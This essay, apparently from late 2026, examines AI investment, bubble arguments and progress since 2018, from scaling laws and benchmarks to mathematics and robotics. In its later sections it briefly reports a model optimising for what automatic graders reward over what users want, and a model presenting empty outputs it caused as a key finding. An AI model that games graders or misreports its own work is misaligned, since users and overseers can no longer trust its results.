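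In 2025 the doubts were mostly about money. DeepSeek's reasoning model, released that January, seemed cheap to train, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. In August many users found GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, a smaller advance than they had expected. The same month, MIT's NANDA project reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a finding Senator cites in his comparison with expert systems. The difficulty was real, but the 95 percent figure is a weak estimate of it, because the project relied largely on interviews and a small survey and counted a pilot as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

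Private investment in AI rose from $151 billion to a record $345 billion that year, and nearly half of it went to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and the like.

### Kautz's case against a third winter

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, disagreed. In *The Third AI Summer*, a lecture he gave in 2020 and published in 2022, he judged a third winter unlikely. Investment was falling when the lecture was published, but no third winter followed.

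The strongest reason to agree with him is that many different kinds of people now pay for AI. In the 1970s, a policy change at one agency could leave the leading American laboratories short of money. *AI Winter Sets In*, which seems to date from 2019, argues that AI had begun to earn significant revenue and depended less than ever on government money. Observers at the time worried that DeepMind had cost Alphabet $570 million, an amount OpenAI could lose in a week by late 2026.

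Private investment in 2025 was very concentrated, which weakens this argument. Twenty-eight deals were worth more than $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and American companies received 83 percent of the money. Companies still have far more customers than ARPA's laboratories did, but they have few large backers, many of which are investing in the same handful of firms.

### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a period in which investors pay much more for assets than the earnings can justify, and a winter is what might follow if the bubble bursts. By late 2026 the leading AI firms had very large sales and very large losses, so there was good evidence on both sides of the debate over whether AI was in a bubble.

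Sales had grown extremely fast. Stanford HAI puts annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in early 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, its main American rival. By the end of November, OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. It had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Comparing the two firms can be misleading because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI turned out to use that method.

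Costs had grown too. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI was therefore spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

In September 2025 OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026, and it must also pay other suppliers and its staff. OpenAI can afford the contract if its revenue doubles again, but if revenue stays flat, it will need investors to cover a larger shortfall than any start-up has faced.

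Those who see a bubble also point out that chip and cloud companies invest in AI firms, which spend much of the money on the investors' chips and cloud services. These sales help justify the investors' share prices. Unless outside customers eventually pay, the whole arrangement will shrink at once. Chips also age quickly. The optical cable that telephone companies laid in the 1990s was still useful years after the internet bubble burst, but a data centre full of five-year-old chips is worth much less.

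The first argument against a bubble is that AI is widely used. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, although very few had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, at any scale. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study Stanford HAI summarises, asked Americans how much money they would accept to go without generative AI for a month. The answers imply a total value to users of $172 billion a year. The average was $125 a month but the median was only $11.40, so a small group values these tools very highly and most people value them much less. Most users also pay little or nothing, so this value is not income that AI companies can use to repay loans.

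The other defence is that the biggest spenders can afford a mistake. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have more than doubled their capital spending since late 2022, but they pay for much of it out of profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services. A fall in their share prices would hurt shareholders but would not close the laboratories. This argument is convincing for Google, but much less so for OpenAI or the companies that borrow to build data centres.

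The evidence so far does not point to a winter, though some of the financing looks like a bubble, especially where a firm's obligations assume several more years of doubling. Investors can be right about a technology and wrong about who will profit from it. Investors in the internet, Senator's example of a boom that justified itself, still went through a crash.

### How investment can fall while systems improve

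Investment follows expected profits, which depend on more than a model's ability. Competition can lower the price of a model even as it improves. Interest rates can rise, as they did in 2022. Cheaper training can also reduce the need for investment, as Nvidia's shareholders feared when DeepSeek's model came out.

Computing equipment also stays in use after investment falls. Suppose a company owns 100 units of equipment, buys 50 more each year and retires a fifth of what it has. After a year it has 130. If it cuts its purchases by 44 percent, as much as AI investment fell between 2021 and 2023, it buys 28 units and still ends the year with 108. The new chips are faster than the ones it retired, so its total compute grows by more than 8 percent. Researchers also find ways to get more out of each calculation, which others can copy at little expense.

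Totals can also hide shifts in where the money goes. Overall private investment fell in 2023, but investment in generative AI rose roughly eightfold, to about $25 billion by the AI Index's first count. Money was moving from other kinds of AI company to the kind that was improving fastest. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the two-year fall.

A fall in funding in the late 2020s might do more damage than an earlier one. In 2022 the largest training runs cost roughly $100 million, which a rich company could pay for even in a bad year. Laboratories now need tens of billions of dollars a year for compute, and OpenAI gets much of its share from investors. If they stopped investing, its existing models would keep working and researchers elsewhere would keep finding improvements, but OpenAI would have to postpone or shrink its next models. Progress could then stall after a winter began,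 whereas Piekniewski predicted that the stall would come first.

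## What became of the tasks called hard in 2018

In 2018, critics of deep learning named tasks that it did badly and that they thought more compute would not solve, including translation, reading, common sense, recognising objects in unusual pictures and learning from a few examples. Programs have since improved greatly at all of these. Much of the improvement came from a method of training on unlabelled text that OpenAI described on 11 June 2018, two weeks after Piekniewski's post.

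### Training on text without labels

Piekniewski claimed that only game simulators could supply enough data to make extra compute worthwhile. That was a fair description of image recognition, where people had labelled ImageNet's training pictures by hand. Text doesn't need hand labelling, because a computer can hide the next word of a sentence, have a network guess it, and check the guess against the text. A sentence as short as "The box was in the pen" provides five of these exercises, so a library provides billions.

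OpenAI's model, later called GPT-1, was a Transformer with 117 million weights. Alec Radford and three colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. In the second, they adjusted it to one task at a time with a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as questions about a passage with the right answers marked. The method beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve test sets. On English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, it raised the record from 53 to 59 percent. Pretraining took about one petaflop/s-day, roughly an eightieth of the compute Google had used for its translation network.

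Google described its model BERT that October. Google trained it by hiding about 15 percent of the words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and having it predict them from the words on both sides. Knowing roughly how big inkstands are helps fill the gap in "The inkstand was in the ___", so practice on enough gaps pushes a network to learn such facts, which Bar-Hillel had assumed somebody would have to write down.

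GPT-1 trained on fewer than a billion words. Two years later, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Data was a real limit for models that needed labelled pictures, but language models still had much more text to train on.

### The scaling law

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how extra compute affected the error of language models. Their measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that gives the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it a quarter scores 1.39.

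They found that the loss *L* falls as a small power of the compute *C*:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. A thousand times the compute cuts the loss by about 29 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Language models' average loss fell slowly but regularly as the compute used to train them increased, so a laboratory could train small models and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying for it. Small reductions in loss also came with large changes in what a model could do. GPT-3 used about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1. By this trend, its loss should have been only about a third lower, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without training aimed at those tasks.

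Later work changed the formula in two ways. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and a more realistic formula includes a floor. Researchers also changed their minds about how to spend the compute. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of it into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and its training text should grow at about the same rate. If *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, their estimate was:

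*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on almost five times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1,400 billion |
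| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, answering 68 percent correctly compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

### When pretraining slowed

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the creators of AlexNet, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. So data was a limit again, but at a scale several thousand times larger than in 2018.

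By then laboratories were relying more on what they did after pretraining. They trained models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and from 2024 they used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering, a method DeepSeek later described in detail. Models also did better when they used more compute on each question.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that show how the two kinds of progress were related. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the other methods mostly "harness" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He reported the models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. When it fell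 to about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

For METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues from the same figures that pretraining never stalled.

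Mowshowitz has the better account of those three years. Progress in pretraining was close to a plateau, but it was a poor guide to ability, which kept rising. The later acceleration is less certain than the slow period. The evidence for it comes from a few OpenAI models tested on OpenAI's own code, and the company's rivals have not published comparable figures. The fall in loss could also partly reflect training data that looked more like the test data.

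### Translation and reading

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced a program that translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals, judging by ratings of single sentences. In August researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh showed whole articles to translators, who clearly preferred the human versions. Mistakes such as an inconsistent name or a wrong pronoun cannot be seen in a single sentence.

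Machine translation was already becoming less limited by the supply of human-translated text. BLEU, a standard score, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. The best score for English into German on one common test was 28.4 in 2017. In August 2018, Facebook and Google researchers reached 35 by using German sentences that had no English counterpart. They had one program translate the German into rough English, then trained another on the resulting pairs.

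General language models later overtook specialised translation programs. At the annual machine translation contest in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose chat model from Anthropic, came first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers still included "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their report. Translation remains hard for languages with little text online.

Programs improved faster at reading comprehension. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on SQuAD, a Stanford test in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a passage. Headlines overstated the result, because a program could often succeed by finding the phrase that looked most like an answer. That June, Stanford added 50,000 questions that the passages do not answer. A strong program that had scored 86 on the original test scored 66 on the new version, where people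 score 89. BERT reached 83 a few months later, and by the end of 2019 several programs had passed the human score.

The trick Marcus had described, adding an irrelevant sentence, kept misleading models for longer. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that some of the kiwi fruit somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the smaller ones from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent.

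### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If the last word were "small," "it" would be the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, which resemble Bar-Hillel's box and pen example, and named them after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar one. The sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so counting which words occur together should not help.

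The Winograd Schema Challenge asks programs to work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, and guessing gets half the puzzles right. In the only formal contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 percent. In June 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google got nearly 64 percent with language models that had not been trained on the puzzles. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the sentence the models rated more probable. A year later, programs based on BERT's successors reached 90 percent, close to human scores, after extra training on similar puzzles. In 2022 several specialists, including Gary Marcus, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

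The sceptics did not accept that machines now had common sense. The Winograd schemas had turned out to be easier to solve without it than expected, which is a fault in the test as well as an achievement of the programs. The sceptics' forecast was still wrong. Levesque had designed the schemas so that statistics about words would not solve them, but programs solved them by using such statistics on a large enough scale.

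### Image recognition

On ImageNet, AlexNet's first guess was right for about 63 percent of the test pictures. On 2 May 2018, almost four weeks before Piekniewski wrote that vision had saturated, Facebook reported reaching 85 percent by pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, using the users' hashtags as labels. By 2022 the best score was about 91 percent. That left little room for improvement, since by one estimate about 6 percent of the test labels were wrong.

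A better question was whether networks could recognise things in pictures unlike those in the training set, and the 2018 critics had a strong case that they did this poorly. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions on the web. It scored 76 percent on ImageNet, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, without using any of those examples itself. On photographs that researchers had chosen because they fooled earlier networks, the standard network got 3 percent right and CLIP got 77 percent. On sketches, the standard network got 25 percent and CLIP got 60 percent. Wider data had fixed much of the problem, although 60 percent on sketches is well below what a person can do.

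### Learning from a few examples

GPT-3 introduced a new way of learning from few examples. A user types several solved problems followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Given example sums, it correctly answered every two-digit addition, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit additions. A person who can add two-digit numbers uses the same rule for four digits, so GPT-3 had not learned the full rule. Marcus's networks, which could copy even numbers but not odd ones, had the same weakness.

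François Chollet, one of the sceptics of 2018, built a test of this ability in 2019. Each puzzle in his set, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do many of them. GPT-3 scored zero, and in 2024 GPT-4o, trained with vastly more compute, scored about 5 percent. This was the best evidence for a stall at the time. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more compute per puzzle.

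Chollet's organisation responded with harder versions. On the second, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90 percent, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The third consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent on this version and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who found that the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

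MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. The older models on the same chart were tested without one, so the chart overstates the improvement. Letting a model keep its reasoning is reasonable, however, and the score is still valid. The ARC Prize team also cautioned that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

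### Forecasts and outcomes

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A second survey in 2022 repeated the questions. Alexander compared the forecasts from both with what had happened by early 2023 (*Through a Glass Darkly*, 2023). The table gives the year by which the researchers thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached.

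| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
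| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2059 | 2037 | 2026 |

Alexander judged the 2016 group "just right" overall because they predicted six milestones too early and six too late. His best example, the essay, is weaker than it looks. He gives the 2016 forecast as 2023, but the published figure is 2026, probably because the two figures combine the answers differently. The pattern of errors is more useful than the average. Researchers expected AI to reach the milestones in robotics and some video games sooner than it did, and those in language, programming and mathematics later.

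The 2022 group's forecasts were worse. They put the poker milestone five years in the future, although a program had reached it three years earlier. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's count, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have moved six years if researchers had simply given the same length of time in both.

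Forecasting contests with prizes did no better at first. In 2021 skilled forecasters predicted scores for June 2022, and the blog Planned Obsolescence compared them with the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 57 percent on MMLU, and it scored 68. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, they expected 13 percent and thought anything over 20 very unlikely, but the best model scored 50. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," the paper that introduced the problems, had warned that more scale alone would not be enough. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who ran the contest, was more pessimistic than the forecasters in 2021, but his predictions for 2023 were about right.

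*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) studied 69 questions from another contest. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. This is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag. However, Prieto doubts some of the non-benchmark measures, because one of them counted supercomputers that mostly do no AI work.

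Some people who strongly expected rapid progress have forecast it well. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, judges that Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Matthews is not a neutral judge, since he works for a grant-maker that has long funded work on AI risk, but he is also retracting the scepticism he held in 2015.

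Researchers' estimates of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people have also moved. In the 2016 survey, they gave even odds of this happening by 2061, and in the 2022 survey, by 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports 2060 from a survey in late 2019, for a slightly weaker definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and the date fell to 2047. Estimates hardly moved in the years when researchers were developing the methods behind ChatGPT, and shifted after its release.

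That survey also asked how long AI would take to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The estimate was 27 years, which would be 2050.

### Mathematics in late 2026

AI solved one in three of the tasks called hard in 2018. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check by reading. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

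The reasons to trust the certificate don't depend on Claude. A small program called the kernel tests each step against a few logical rules. Volunteers ran several independent checkers on the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, these checkers are written in different languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

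According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics that Alpöge had not fully mastered. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" but said that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided about the prize, whose rules predate AI.

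Mathematics tests are nearly exhausted too. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, launched a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath in 2024, and the best models at the time solved under 2 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest level, which was added later, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

As of late 2026, these results count against the claim that deep learning stalled in 2018, but they don't show equal progress on every kind of task. Mathematics written in Lean can be scored instantly and with certainty, as chess and Go can, but most work can't be scored this way.

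### Unreliable and uneven performance

The 2018 complaint that has held up best is that a deep network can perform very well on average and still fail without warning. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91 percent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). At that rate, an accountant would still have to find the roughly one answer in ten that was wrong.

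Ability is also uneven across subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6 Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an automatic grader would mark highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more to do on making its models nice to work with.

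In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the gap between benchmarks and jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026).

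The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required them to use judgment or infer a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful junior researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

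A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

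The test covers only a few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff graded the results, so the exact percentages mean little. The result still matters because the test measures something that benchmarks leave out. If a document meets 82 percent of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest, which can take nearly as long as doing the job. Models can also cross the threshold one task at a time. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

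### Learning from experience

Critics in 2018 also said that what a network learns transfers poorly to new situations. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that the best models now handle unfamiliar games well, but each of those games is short. Epoch AI tested longer-term learning by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, while keeping notes. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience".

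Players build a deck of cards before each game, and by a simple count there are 32 basic types. Epoch AI found that the models used only a small part of that range, and that newer models tried no more of it than older ones. The models struggled even with a written strategy guide. A person who plays the same game twenty times normally gets better at it and keeps the improvement, but a language model's weights stay fixed once its training ends, so it has to rely on notes to carry over anything from earlier games.

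The finding may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. Models have also improved quickly at games before. Mantell and Stewart note that in six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Robots

Piekniewski's argument about data fits physical skill best. The web contains trillions of words but very few records of what a hand feels and does when it folds a shirt. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube, and it managed the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was because progress came faster in fields with plenty of data.

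General models have started to help with robotics. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent in November 2026. Fable 5.1, from September, had scored 27.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also showed real robots under Fable's control unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, and said that it had never trained the model on some of the tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes an Anthropic employee who expects general methods and compute to work in robotics as they have in other fields. More than doubling a score in two months is fast, but a simulator leaves out many of the difficulties of the physical world, and Anthropic chose which attempts to publish in its video.

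The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a robot to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, and a machine to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis ten years after that, but a machine solved such a mathematical problem first.
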